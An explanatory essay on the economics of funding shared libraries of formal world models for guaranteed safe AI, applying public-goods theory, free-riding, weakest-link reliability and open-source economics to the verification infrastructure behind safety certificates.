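# The economics of shared libraries of formal world models

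## What a shared library of formal models is and what kind of good it is

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how the outputs of an AI system affect its environment. Engineers need one to prove that a system is safe, because a proof can only be about something that has been described exactly. A formal model library is a maintained collection of reusable components for world models, such as models of a transmission line, a warehouse or a delivery lorry, written so that a computer can check proofs about them. Many firms could use the same library to prove their systems safe, and some could do so without helping to pay for it, which economists call free-riding. It is therefore unclear who will pay to build, check and maintain the library, and the answer depends largely on what kind of good it is.

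### World model, specification and certificate

The library is meant to support a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) for approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. They think testing alone cannot supply one, because testers may find unsafe behaviour but can't be sure they haven't missed some. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

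Their alternative has three parts. The world model gives the consequences of any action the AI system might take. The safety specification states mathematically which consequences are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification in the world as modelled, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. The page for *Safeguarded AI*, a programme through which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds such work, describes a certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". Finding that argument may take a great deal of computation, but checking it is far easier. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code.

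Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranking of world models. At the bottom, developers have no explicit model at all, or only a black-box simulator learned from data. Higher up are causal models that experts in the field have fully audited, and above those are models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. A shared library belongs in the upper part of this range, because firms could share a black-box simulator as a file, but nobody could read it to judge whether it suited a new use.

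A specification differs from a goal. One entry in a notebook on the ARIA programme by Ink & Switch, a software research lab, describes a vaccine shipment stuck in transit while its container warms up. The controller may continue the journey, pause it in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock. The goal is to keep waste, delay and cost low. The specification lists things the controller must never do, including delivering a batch that has failed a quality assessment or still awaits one, and diverting stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.

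To put this in symbols, let C be the controller, M the world model and φ the specification. A certificate establishes a statement of the form

P(C acting in M violates φ) ≤ p

where p is zero if the verifier has found an outright proof. When neither a proof nor a firm bound is within reach, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of the bound that converges as the computer runs for longer.

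The certified statement includes M, so a certificate holds only relative to its world model. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that formal guarantees "are only as good as the model". Another entry in the notebook, which Ink & Switch published in September 2026, gives an example. A supplier has to keep a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen from running dry, and under one ordering rule it sends a tanker each time the customer has drawn 8 units. The rule ignores the nitrogen that boils off as heat leaks through the tank's walls. In the model, the tank can therefore run empty before the customer has drawn 8 units since the last order, in which case no new order goes out and the production line stops for good. If the modeller had left out boil-off, the model would not have shown this problem. A verifier could then have correctly certified that the line never stops for good under this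 rule, and the real line would still have stopped.

### Two firms and one grid model

Dalrymple and colleagues name power grids as one application. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that has guided the ARIA programme since May 2026, also uses the example of a neural network controlling a grid. The following case is hypothetical.

Firm A sells a controller that decides how much each generator on a regional grid should produce. To certify it, the firm takes three components from a shared library:

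- a model of the lines, which gives the load on each line for any pattern of generation and demand, and the load at which the line trips
- a model of the generators, which covers how fast each one can change its output and how often it fails
- a model of demand, which sets out a whole range of paths that consumption might follow, so that the proof has to hold for every path in the range.

Firm A joins the three into one world model. It then writes a specification, for instance that the probability of any line tripping on a given day stays below one in a million, and searches for a certificate. The grid operator runs the checker, reads the specification and the models, and decides whether to accept the result.

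A year later firm B arrives with a different controller. It can't use firm A's certificate, which covers only firm A's controller, so it must find its own. But it can reuse the models of lines, generators and demand unchanged, and perhaps the specification as well. Firm A loses nothing except some of its head start in the market, and its certificate is as strong as before.

The two firms also share the library's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how such mistakes limit safety guarantees. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and a proof shows that the controller is safe in the model for n steps, then the controller is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps over a year, n is 8,760. If ε is one in 100,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 92 per cent chance of safety over the year. If better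 modelling cuts ε to one in a million, the guaranteed chance rises above 99 per cent for both firms, whichever of them paid for the improvement.

A shared library may not contain every component a firm needs. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and note that the right level of detail depends on the system's context of use. If firm B's controller also switches large batteries on and off, and the library has no battery component, firm B has to build one before it can prove that the controller meets its specification. Firm B can then choose whether to contribute the component to the library.

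### The claim that costs can be spread

Developers have a reason to skip expensive safety measures. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that some forms of guaranteed safe AI could ease this problem, because most of the cost would be paid only once and later systems would also benefit. They contrast this with thorough empirical testing, which a developer would presumably have to pay for again with each new system.

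The shared groundwork is a fixed cost, so the cost per system falls as more systems use it. If the groundwork costs F, each verification costs a further v, and N systems use the groundwork, the cost per system is F/N + v. With invented figures of £10 million for F and £200,000 for v, certifying a single system costs £10.2 million, while certifying twenty costs £700,000 each.

The cost of the groundwork can be divided by N only if the groundwork is as intact for the twentieth system as it was for the first. The claim that costs can be spread therefore assumes that the groundwork is what economists call a non-rival good, although Dalrymple and colleagues do not put it in those terms. The reusable items they list are safety specifications and verification methods, so it is an inference that world models can be reused in the same way. The inference is reasonable, since a model is also text that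 anyone can copy, but the case for reuse is weaker for models than for methods because a model has to fit its setting.

They also don't specify who owns the N systems. A developer that certifies twenty of its own systems can recover F from the savings, so nobody has to persuade it to pay. If twenty developers certify one system each, the total saving is the same, but each would rather another developer paid F.

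### What exists so far

HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes one small library of this kind, built by the SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) team, which the start-up leads within the ARIA programme. During 2025 the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. It used the interviews to build a library of supply-chain processes, and worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded groups to turn those processes into mathematical models. For refrigerated medicines, the world model would hold the expected conditions on each leg of a journey, the alternative routes, the product's heat tolerance and the stock available to replace a spoiled batch.

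HASH planned its first pilots with multinational firms for 2026, so there is not yet evidence that unrelated firms can certify systems against its library. HASH's tools are more developed than its models. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for the kind of diagram the team uses for its models. Petrinaut is open source, but HASH does not give licence terms for the model library.

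No mature general library exists. In May 2026 Ammann described the languages for writing such models, and the infrastructure for storing and checking them, as things the programme was still trying to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and calls them "challenging to construct". Evidence about how people would pay for such a library therefore has to come from similar resources, such as the mathematical proof library mathlib, open-source software and the models that firms in some industries already share. Each comparison fits some parts of the library better than others.

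### Four types of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one user's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. The two properties are independent, so there are four types of good.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a subscription database | Public good: a published theorem |

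The type of good matters because each can fail in a different way. Sellers can charge for private goods and club goods, so a market will usually supply them, but a club that charges for something it could copy at no cost excludes people it could have served for free. Sellers cannot charge for access to public goods or common-pool resources because they cannot keep people out, and users can also deplete a common-pool resource. Club goods are non-rival only until they become crowded, when additional members start to interfere with one another's use.

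Rivalry depends mostly on the good itself, while excludability also depends on what the owner decides. The same file is a public good on an open website and a club good behind a password, and its owner can quickly switch it from one to the other.

### The parts of the library

"The library" is a convenient name for at least five things, and they do not all belong in the same cell of the table.

| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good |
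|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the models | No | Only while the owner withholds it | Public if open, club if closed |
| Reviewers' time | Yes | Depends on who controls the queue | Common-pool or private |
| Validation data | No | Yes | Club |
| Timely updates | No | Yes, until general release | Club at first, public later |
| Signed attestations | No, once issued | Yes | Club |

The library's text consists of definitions, equations and the accompanying proofs. It best fits the textbook account of a public good, if the maintainers publish it. ARIA does this with the tools it funds, which are open source or permissively licensed by default. A closed licence is also possible, but people who rely on a certificate must be able to inspect the model behind it, which limits how much the owner can hide.

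Unlike text, reviewers' time is scarce. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the generator model describes real generators. Someone who knows about generators has to read the model, and an hour spent on firm A's contribution cannot be spent on firm B's. Ammann expects this review to become more important as machines take over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit carefully. When volunteers review whatever anyone submits, their time is a common-pool resource that too many poor submissions can exhaust, but when a firm hires the same experts to review its own models, it buys a private good.

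Validation means testing whether a world model matches the part of the world it describes, which requires measurements from that part of the world. These data are non-rival as evidence, because one firm's use leaves them intact for the next, but they can lose their value as a trade secret once competitors have them. The obstacle to sharing is therefore seldom the cost of copying. Companies can easily exclude others from the data, which usually sit on their own servers, and HASH found that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share them for contractual, technical or commercial reasons. HASH generated synthetic data so that it could build prototypes without such records, but it says that proper validation still needs the proprietary data. A firm could in principle publish the result of a test, such as an estimate of ε for one component, and keep the measurements private. The result would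 then be a public good even though the data remained excludable.

Models also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case an earlier safety assessment might no longer hold. On the grid, new lines open and demand shifts. An update costs nothing to copy once it is written, but when a firm receives it can matter a great deal. A firm with a live controller wants the correction immediately, so maintainers could sell early access and publish the update for everyone some months later. After each update, a firm would have to check its certificate again, because a certificate holds only for the version of the model used in the proof.

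An attestation is a signed statement by a responsible body that a given version of a component meets stated requirements. Its value depends on who signs it. Ammann observes that a proof's value depends entirely on how many parties are prepared to act on it, and that a regulator or customer who took no part in the verification needs a reason to trust that it concerns the right system. Anyone can copy the words of an attestation, but the signatory can grant only paying members the right to rely on it and to hold the signatory to account if it proves wrong. The assessor's time is rival, like any reviewer's, but once the body has signed for version 4 of the generator model, a hundred members can rely on that signature as easily as one.

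People who disagree over who will pay for the library may be thinking of different parts of it. An economist who predicts that firms will underfund it may have in mind the published text and the volunteers who review it. A founder who expects firms to pay may be thinking of timely updates and signed attestations, which a company can sell. Both can be right, and the only remaining disagreement is whether revenue from the updates and attestations will also fund the free text and its review. This matters because the parts depend on one another: an attestation is worth little if nobody has paid for the review behind it, and firm B gains nothing from free models that no grid operator will accept.

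## The argument that firms will underfund the library

The argument that firms will underfund a shared library applies mainly to the published models and the review behind them, which the library cannot charge for. Each firm compares what it pays with what it gains, and ignores what other firms gain. If every firm reasons this way, the library receives less money than would be best for the firms as a group, a result economists call underprovision.

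### How much spending is enough

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954. For an ordinary good such as bread, it is worth baking another loaf if one buyer values it at more than the loaf costs to make. When a good is non-rival, every user benefits from the same unit, so the value of another unit is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Spending should rise until that sum has fallen to the cost of the unit:

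MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

Here G is the amount of the good, MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to firm i (its gain from a little more of the good), and MC is the marginal cost. If G is the number of pounds spent on the library, the marginal cost is always one pound, so the last pound spent should bring the firms a combined benefit of exactly one pound.

Samuelson also saw that this condition is hard to use because users can hide how much they value a good in the hope of free-riding on others, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*. If a library billed firms according to the benefits they declared, they would have a reason to understate them. If it instead asked the same firms to support a bid for government money, they would probably declare much larger benefits. Economists have designed payment schemes under which users do best by reporting truthfully, but one well-known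 scheme needs very large payments to work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

Hammond also describes an early objection by the economist Stephen Enke, who pointed out that most goods supplied by governments, such as roads and hospitals, get worse as more people use them. Samuelson agreed that most real cases are blends of public and private goods. The library is also a blend because reviewers' time is rival. But every user of a shared component benefits from what a reviewer finds in it, so the firms can still use the condition to decide how many hours of review are worth buying.

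### An example with twenty firms

In this invented example, twenty firms use an open library, and G is the total amount spent on it each year, in millions of pounds. Firm i gains vᵢ ln(1 + G) million pounds a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra million spent adds to the gain, but less than the million before it. One large firm, which has many systems to certify, has v = 3, and each of the nineteen small firms has v = 1.

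A firm's marginal benefit is vᵢ/(1 + G), and the firm will pay for more only while this is above one. For a small firm, the first pound returns exactly one pound and every later pound returns less, so the firm never gains by paying. The large firm pays until 3/(1 + G) = 1, which gives G = 2. At that point another pound would return only 33 pence to a small firm.

At the best level, the marginal benefits of all twenty firms add up to the marginal cost of 1. The values of v sum to 22, so 22/(1 + G) = 1, and G = 21.

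| Per year | Each firm decides alone | Best level |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | £2m | £21m |
| Benefit to all firms | £24.2m | £68.0m |
| Net benefit | £22.2m | £47.0m |

The firms therefore forgo almost £25 million a year together, and all of them could be better off. If they shared the £21 million in proportion to their benefits, a small firm would pay about £955,000 and receive £3.09 million in benefits. Its net gain would be £2.14 million, compared with £1.10 million when it pays nothing and the large firm spends £2 million. The large firm's net gain would rise from £1.30 million to £6.41 million.

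But each small firm would still be tempted to leave. If one stopped paying while the others carried on, it would save £955,000 and lose only about £44,000 in benefit. The arrangement therefore needs something to keep firms paying, or it needs to be replaced. The main options are public money, a consortium that collects dues from its members, rules that the users make and enforce themselves, and pledges that bind only if enough other firms pledge.

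### How the gap depends on the curve

Nobody has measured how much firms would gain from a library of formal models, so the logarithm is only a convenient guess. Other curves give quite different results for the same twenty firms.

| Benefit to firm i | Spending when firms decide alone | Best level | Share of the best net benefit that firms reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2vᵢ√G | £9m | £484m | 25% |
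| vᵢ ln(1 + G) | £2m | £21m | 47% |
| vᵢ(1 − e⁻ᴳ) | £1.1m | £3.1m | 76% |

The square-root curve would suit a general library that can always expand into another industry. With the last curve, benefits level off quickly, as they might for a library that covers one type of warehouse and is almost complete after a few million pounds. Firms underfund the library under all three curves, but under the last they lose only about a quarter of what they could have had.

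The three curves also assume that even a small sum buys something useful. This may be wrong, because firms cannot prove much with half a modelling language. Suppose the logarithmic curve applies only once spending reaches £10 million, and that anything less is wasted. A £10 million library would be worth £7.2 million to the large firm, so it would not pay for one alone, and the library would get no funding. Yet the library would be worth £52.8 million to all twenty firms together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-person version, in which a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 to each listener. Either listener would lose 50 by paying for it alone, so neither does, although each would gain 25 by splitting the bill.

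### The large firm pays for everyone

In the twenty-firm example, the large firm receives 14 per cent of the benefit and pays the whole cost. The economist Mancur Olson calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry that restates his 1965 theory. The small firms benefit without doing anything dishonest, because once the firm with the greatest demand has bought as much as it wants, the others automatically receive the same amount, which is more than they would have bought for themselves.

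Olson reports that larger parties have carried a disproportionate share of the cost in military alliances, international organisations and cartels, but that the imbalance is less extreme in practice than in simple models. One reason is that a party that gets a good for free has more money left and may spend some of it on more of the good. The result that all nineteen small firms contribute exactly zero is therefore partly a product of the assumptions.

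If another small firm replaced the large one, nobody would pay anything, although the best level of spending would still be £19 million. A firm's share of the benefit from anything it does for the group shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth among ten identical firms to a millionth among a million. In a small group, Olson thinks, each member also notices whether the others pay and can bargain with them, sometimes until they reach the best level for the group. The underfunding argument is therefore weaker for a library with three or four large users than for one with hundreds of small ones.

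For larger groups, Olson thinks voluntary action needs "selective incentives", which reward those who pay or punish those who do not. Professional associations, for example, offer their members publications, insurance and certification. A library could try offering its attestations to members in the same way.

### Matching the theory to the library's tasks

The twenty-firm example assumes that all contributions are interchangeable, but for many of the library's tasks they are not. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three ways a shared system's reliability can depend on the effort of the people responsible for it.

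| Case | Reliability depends on | Example from the library | Who determines the result when firms act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Collecting measurements to test the demand model | The firm with the most to gain per pound of cost |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Keeping every component of a world model sound | The firm with the least to gain per pound of cost |
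| Best shot | The highest effort | Finding one good definition of a line failure | The firm with the most to gain per pound of cost |

Measurements are a case of total effort because a thousand hours of readings from firm A and a thousand from firm B make two thousand. Varian shows that firms acting alone always do too little of this kind of work. The firm that does it may also not be the one that can do it for the least money. Suppose a grid operator could test the generator model for half what it would cost a controller company, but would gain only a third as much from the result. The controller company then has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, so it does the testing at twice the price.

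Varian finds that when firms decide one after another instead of at the same time, reliability either stays the same or falls. If two firms have similar stakes, the first to commit to paying nothing can leave the other to fund the library alone. Each may therefore prefer to announce early that it has no budget for the library.

A best-shot task needs only one success. Once someone has found a good definition of a line failure, a second team gains little by looking for another. In Varian's model, as in the total-effort case, one firm does all the work and stops when its own gains no longer cover the cost.

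### Why soundness resembles the weakest link

A component is sound if the real object never does anything that the component rules out. For example, a generator model is unsound if it rules out output falling by more than 5 per cent in a minute, but a real generator can lose 20 per cent. A certificate that relies on that model may be worthless, however good the other components are.

Suppose a world model joins forty components, each of which is sound with probability 0.99, and suppose their errors are independent. The probability that all forty are sound is

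0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

So there is about a one in three chance that at least one component is wrong. The model is less reliable than it would be in Varian's weakest-link case, where the whole is as reliable as its worst part, which here would be 0.99. For the whole model to reach 0.99, each component would have to be sound with probability 0.99975, or one faulty component in 4,000.

Improving the weakest component first helps the most. If one of the forty components has a probability of only 0.80, the probability for the whole model is 0.54. Raising that component to 0.99 increases the model's probability to 0.67, whereas perfecting any other component would add only about half a percentage point.

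This calculation can overstate the risk, for two reasons. A certificate depends only on the components it uses, so a model with three components, each sound with probability 0.99, would be fully sound with probability 0.97. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same few people may review many components and misunderstand the same thing each time. This correlation makes it more likely that all forty are sound, but when one is wrong, several others probably are too.

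One of Varian's results counts against the underfunding argument. In a weakest-link task with identical firms, each firm acting alone chooses the level of effort that is best for the group, however many firms there are. Suppose each of n firms maintains one component with effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gains v if the whole system works, which happens with probability P(x). A firm won't do more than the others, because the extra effort would be wasted. If it does less, the whole system suffers, including its own certificates. So the highest effort that each firm is willing to match satisfies vP′(x) = c, where P′ is the rate at which the probability rises with effort. The best effort for the group satisfies nvP′(x) = nc, which reduces to the same condition.

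A real library probably wouldn't meet the conditions for this result. Its users would differ, and its reliability would depend on the least interested firm, which might be a battery company that contributed one model for a project it has since dropped. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is likely to include someone with higher costs. Also, if every firm expects the others to be careless, each does best by being careless too, although Varian thinks firms would tend to settle on the highest level of care they can sustain, since they all prefer it.

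Someone else can also repair a neglected file, which is not true of a link in a chain. If the battery company loses interest, the large firm can fix the battery model. This protects the library from its least interested contributor, but the large firm is then paying for everyone again.

### Reporting an error

Firms will discover many errors only when they try to use a component. One report is enough to warn everybody, but writing it takes time and may reveal what the firm is building. Diekmann (1985) analysed a game with this structure in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, in which everyone benefits if one person acts, but each person would rather someone else did. A firm is better off reporting an error if it expects the others to stay silent, but not if it expects one of them to report it.

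Suppose n firms have all noticed the same error. Reporting costs a firm c, and if nobody reports, each firm suffers harm H. If the firms all behave alike, they must each report with a probability that makes reporting and silence equally costly, since otherwise they would all report or all stay silent, and in either case one of them would do better by switching. Let q be the probability that a given firm stays silent. Silence does harm only if the other n − 1 firms are silent too, so

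c = H × qⁿ⁻¹

and the probability that nobody reports is

qⁿ = (c/H)^(n/(n−1))

If reporting costs a firm a tenth of the harm, H, that it suffers when nobody reports, then with two firms, each reports 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1 per cent. With twenty firms, each reports only about 11 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 9 per cent. The expected total harm rises from 0.02H to about 1.8H, because it is more likely that nobody reports and more firms are harmed when that happens.

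The cost of reporting may be well above a tenth of the harm, because a firm that reports an error in a component may undermine its own certificate. If reporting costs half the harm, the chance that no firm reports the error is 25 per cent with two firms and 48 per cent with twenty.

The calculation assumes that every firm has noticed the error, but in practice someone is more likely to notice it if twenty firms use the component than if two do. The cost of fixing the error may also fall when several firms work on it, for instance if one reproduces it and another finds its cause. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a volunteer's cost that falls as others join in. Larger groups can then be more likely to succeed if the cost of volunteering is low enough.

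Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave every member but one a $10 bonus. Any of those with a bonus could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the member without one would receive the same as the volunteer. The researchers took volunteering at the first possible instant to mean that a subject wanted to be the one to pay. The share of such subjects ranged from 15 per cent, when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, to 36 per cent, when it cost $1 and the experimenters announced the donors' names.

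Even at the lower figure, the chance that a group of twenty contains no such person is about 4 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for a group of two. This evidence suggests that a larger group would be better at reporting errors, the opposite of what Diekmann's game predicts. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers can overcome free-riding unless a task needs many people to take part. That is encouraging for error reports but much less so for the review of forty components. The subjects were also risking a few dollars of their own, whereas an engineer who finds a fault in a shared model may need permission to report it from an employer whose certificate depends on that model.

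### Free-riding on certificates

A firm can also benefit from the trust that other firms' work has earned. For example, a company that sells a grid controller can benefit this way even if it has never contributed to the library.

1. The company needs models of lines, generators and demand. It downloads them and saves perhaps £2 million of modelling work.
2. The company proves that its controller is safe relative to those models. The proof is as valid as a contributor's would be, because its validity has nothing to do with who paid for the models.
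3. The company shows the certificate to a regulator or a customer, who accepts it partly because earlier certificates based on the same models have held up. The company wins the contract and keeps the revenue.
4. Someone later discovers that the generator model is wrong. Regulators and customers begin to doubt every certificate that relies on it, and perhaps other components as well. The company loses some business, but so do all the other users, so it bears only a small part of the total loss.

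The first three steps do no harm in themselves, since the models are non-rival, but harm arises when nobody pays for a review. Suppose that a thorough review of the generator model would cost £500,000 and would cut the chance of a serious error later coming to light from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose also that such an error would cost each of twenty firms £5 million in new proofs and lost sales. The review is then worth £100,000 to each firm and £2 million to all of them, four times its cost, but no firm has a reason to pay for it alone.

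A firm has its own reasons to check a model. If its controller blacks out a city, the firm may have to pay for the damage, and its name will be in the newspapers. These reasons weaken if the firm can say that it used the same model as the rest of the industry.

Legal liability could give firms more reason to contribute. For total-effort tasks, Varian shows that effort reaches the best level if the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply has to pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, the fine would be £95 million, so the review would be worth £2 million to that firm and it would spend the £500,000. For weakest-link tasks, Varian finds that a court has to set a standard of care and make a party pay only if it falls short, because making a party pay for failures regardless of how careful it was is not enough in general. But a court would first have to work out who was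 responsible for an error in a model that several firms had edited. Firms might also respond to the threat of a fine by contributing nothing.

### What people do in experiments

So far the argument has assumed that everyone counts only their own costs and gains, but experiments show that people are more generous. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) describes the basic experiment. Four students receive $5 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A student gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in, so someone who cares only about money contributes nothing. If all four put in everything, each goes home with $10.

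Total contributions are generally 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group, though some students give nothing and some give everything. Ledyard concludes that the theories of pure self-interest and pure cooperation are both wrong.

This objection is stronger than it may seem. If the twenty firms were as generous as students in a first round, they would contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the best level, or between £8.4 million and £12.6 million a year. The logarithmic curve is fairly flat at that level of funding, so the firms would get between 87 and 95 per cent of the best possible net benefit, and any remedy could add little.

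The main reply is that contributions decline over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when the same group plays a public goods game repeatedly, contributions start at about half the level that would be best for the group and then fall, though never to zero. Some players may learn that they earn more by giving less. Others are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do and cut back when they see free-riding. A library needs money every year, so this decline matters more to it than generous first contributions. It could open with strong support and be short of reviewers five years later.

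The experiments also differ from the library in how much contributors get back. Ledyard's students got back 50 cents for every dollar they gave. In the twenty-firm example, once spending is near £21 million, another pound returns less than 5 pence to a small firm and about 14 pence to the large one. Ledyard counts the size of this return among the strongest influences on contributions, so when spending is close to the best level, firms would be more tempted to hold back than the students were.

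The students in the basic experiment, however, could not talk to each other or see who had given what. Firms can do both. Face-to-face communication raises contributions, and visible gifts can too. In a field experiment at a public radio station, donors pledged more after hearing about another donor's large contribution. Larger groups also don't always give less, and one set of experiments from 1994 found that group size can have a positive effect.

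It is harder to know whether a company behaves like a student. A student may give away $3 out of a sense of fairness, but a manager has to justify £955,000 to a finance department every year, and the department may ask why the firm is paying for something its competitors get for free. Still, some companies pay for open-source software that they could use for free.

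## The argument that firms will pay anyway, and the record so far

A firm has reason to fund a shared library if it gains more than it spends, and economists who study open-source software have found several ways this can happen. *Guarding the Commons* describes one influential version, von Hippel and von Krogh's "private-collective" model of innovation. In this model, contributors bear the costs themselves and everyone benefits, but contributors also gain something that free-riders do not.

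### Why a firm might pay

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. If a sound generator model costs £3 million to build and would save the largest controller company £5 million, that company will build it whatever the others do. Publishing it afterwards costs little, and other users may find faults that the company missed. This explains how a library could get started, but not how it would reach the right size. The twenty firms in the earlier example are a privileged group, and they still spend only £2 million a year when £21 million would be best.

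A firm may also pay because the library helps it sell something else. Maurer and Scotchmer (2006), in *Open Source Software*, a survey of the early research, conclude that companies can afford to give code away when it complements something they still sell, such as hardware, support or custom work. For example, the creator of Sendmail, a free program that carried about three-quarters of the internet's email in 2000, founded a company in 1997 to sell enhancements and services. The company paid two engineers to work almost full time on the free version. A battery manufacturer could fund a battery model for the same reason, since grid operators may prefer batteries with certifiable controllers.

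Firms that need different things have less reason to wait for one another to act. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a model by Henkel in which two firms each need two technologies. Each develops the one it values more and takes the other for free. Two grid companies could divide a library this way if one mostly manages power lines and the other mostly batteries. But Maurer and Scotchmer are wary of such models, which assume that firms keep making profits despite competition and that they cannot license technology to each other.

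They also report that firms are less likely to share when they compete closely. That favours a library like HASH's, because drug companies compete mainly on their drugs and much less on how they keep them cold. Rival sellers of grid controllers would have more to lose by sharing. Still, among companies that build the free operating system Linux into devices such as mobile phones, 49 per cent shared at least some code. The most common reasons hardware firms gave were to keep receiving code from others (61 per cent) and to get help finding and fixing bugs (60 per cent).

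Firms can also gain influence over the design by contributing. Maurer and Scotchmer note that manufacturers often join open-source projects to steer them towards their own technology. This motive is risky in a formal model library, because a firm that helps to write the generator model also helps to decide what its own controller must handle. The firm would gain if the model left out a kind of failure that its controller handles badly. Funding given for this reason therefore increases the need for independent review but does not cover its cost.

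### What contributors gain

Much of the work on open-source software comes from individual programmers. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) studied four projects, including Linux and the web server Apache, to understand why skilled people would give their work away. They doubted that altruism was the main reason, since nobody had explained why programmers would be more altruistic than people in other industries.

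A programmer who contributes to open-source software gives up time that could go to other work. In return, they may fix a problem that gets in the way of their job, and may enjoy the work itself. Later they may receive better job offers, easier access to venture capital and the respect of their peers. Lerner and Tirole group these later rewards as the signalling incentive, because they come from showing other people one's ability. *Labor Competition and Open Innovation* (2024) likewise describes open-source contributions as a public CV.

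Signalling works best when the right people can see the work and when the result depends on effort and reveals talent. Open-source projects often meet these conditions, because anyone can read the code and see who wrote it. One study that Maurer and Scotchmer cite found that each promotion above the lowest rank in the Apache project raised a programmer's salary by 13 to 29 per cent.

The same theory predicts which work will attract few people. Lerner and Tirole expect strong incentives to work on operating systems and programming languages, whose main audience is other programmers, and weaker incentives to work on easy-to-use interfaces, technical support and backward compatibility (keeping new versions working with what people built on the old ones). Compatibility matters a great deal to a formal model library, because someone has to make it easy for firms to recheck their certificates after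 each update. But few employers will be impressed by an engineer who kept old proofs running, so that work helps a career less than writing an elegant new definition of a line failure.

### Useful programs that nobody writes

Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, models open source as the private provision of a public good. Each programmer who would use a piece of software decides whether to write it, and whoever writes it gives it to everyone. Lerner and Tirole describe an early version of the model in which only the programmer knows their own cost of doing the work and how much they value the result.

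Let v be what the software is worth to one programmer, c the cost of writing it, and p the chance that someone else writes it. Writing it yields v − c, while waiting yields pv on average, so the programmer writes it only if

v(1 − p) ≥ c

Johnson shows that adding programmers does not necessarily raise the chance of success. More people could do the work, but each has more reason to wait for someone else to do it, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

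As an invented example, suppose that the cost to each programmer of writing the software is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times what it is worth to them. A lone programmer writes it 50 per cent of the time. If two programmers follow the same rule, the chance that at least one writes it is 44 per cent, and with twenty it is 48 per cent.

Johnson uses the model to explain why some useful programs go unwritten. In the model, this happens when a program is valuable to its users as a group but not valuable enough to any one person who could write it. The review of the generator model in the earlier example went unfunded for the same reason.

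Open source is less likely to produce software for people who cannot program, because the people who value it most cannot write it. Maurer and Scotchmer cite Johnson for the argument that open source produces more utilities, the small tools programmers use themselves, than applications for ordinary users. Grid operators and regulators would be the ordinary users of a formal model library. They would benefit from plain-language documentation and tools that display a model's assumptions, but the engineers who write the models can mostly manage without either.

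The earlier working paper, *Economics of Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2001), also found that the distribution of effort, as well as its total, is generally inefficient. Dividing software into modules, as a formal model library would, leads to more development only if the number of developers exceeds a critical size, which a specialised library might not reach.

### What open source is worth and what firms pay

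The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, in a 2024 working paper from Harvard Business School. The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the research, describes the method. The researchers used one dataset of open-source code that companies build into their products and another of the code on companies' websites. They then calculated two figures:

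- $4.15 billion is what it would cost to write all the widely used packages again once.
- $8.8 trillion is what it would cost if every company that uses a package had to write its own.

The larger figure is about 2,000 times the smaller one because it counts the same code again for each company that uses it. It is also uncertain, and *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

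Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that without open source, companies would buy code from a firm that had written it once rather than each write their own. An appendix to the working paper estimates the value in this case at only $177 million. The objection is sound, but the lower figure is hard to accept as the full value because it is well below the cost of writing the code once. None of these figures measures how much firms would pay. Both sides accept that a shared library could be worth far more than it costs.

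About 3,000 people, or 5 per cent of the developers, created 96 per cent of the value in the larger figure. A few employers could pay a group of that size, which supports the argument that firms will pay. But this concentration also means that a project can lose much of its capacity when one or two people leave.

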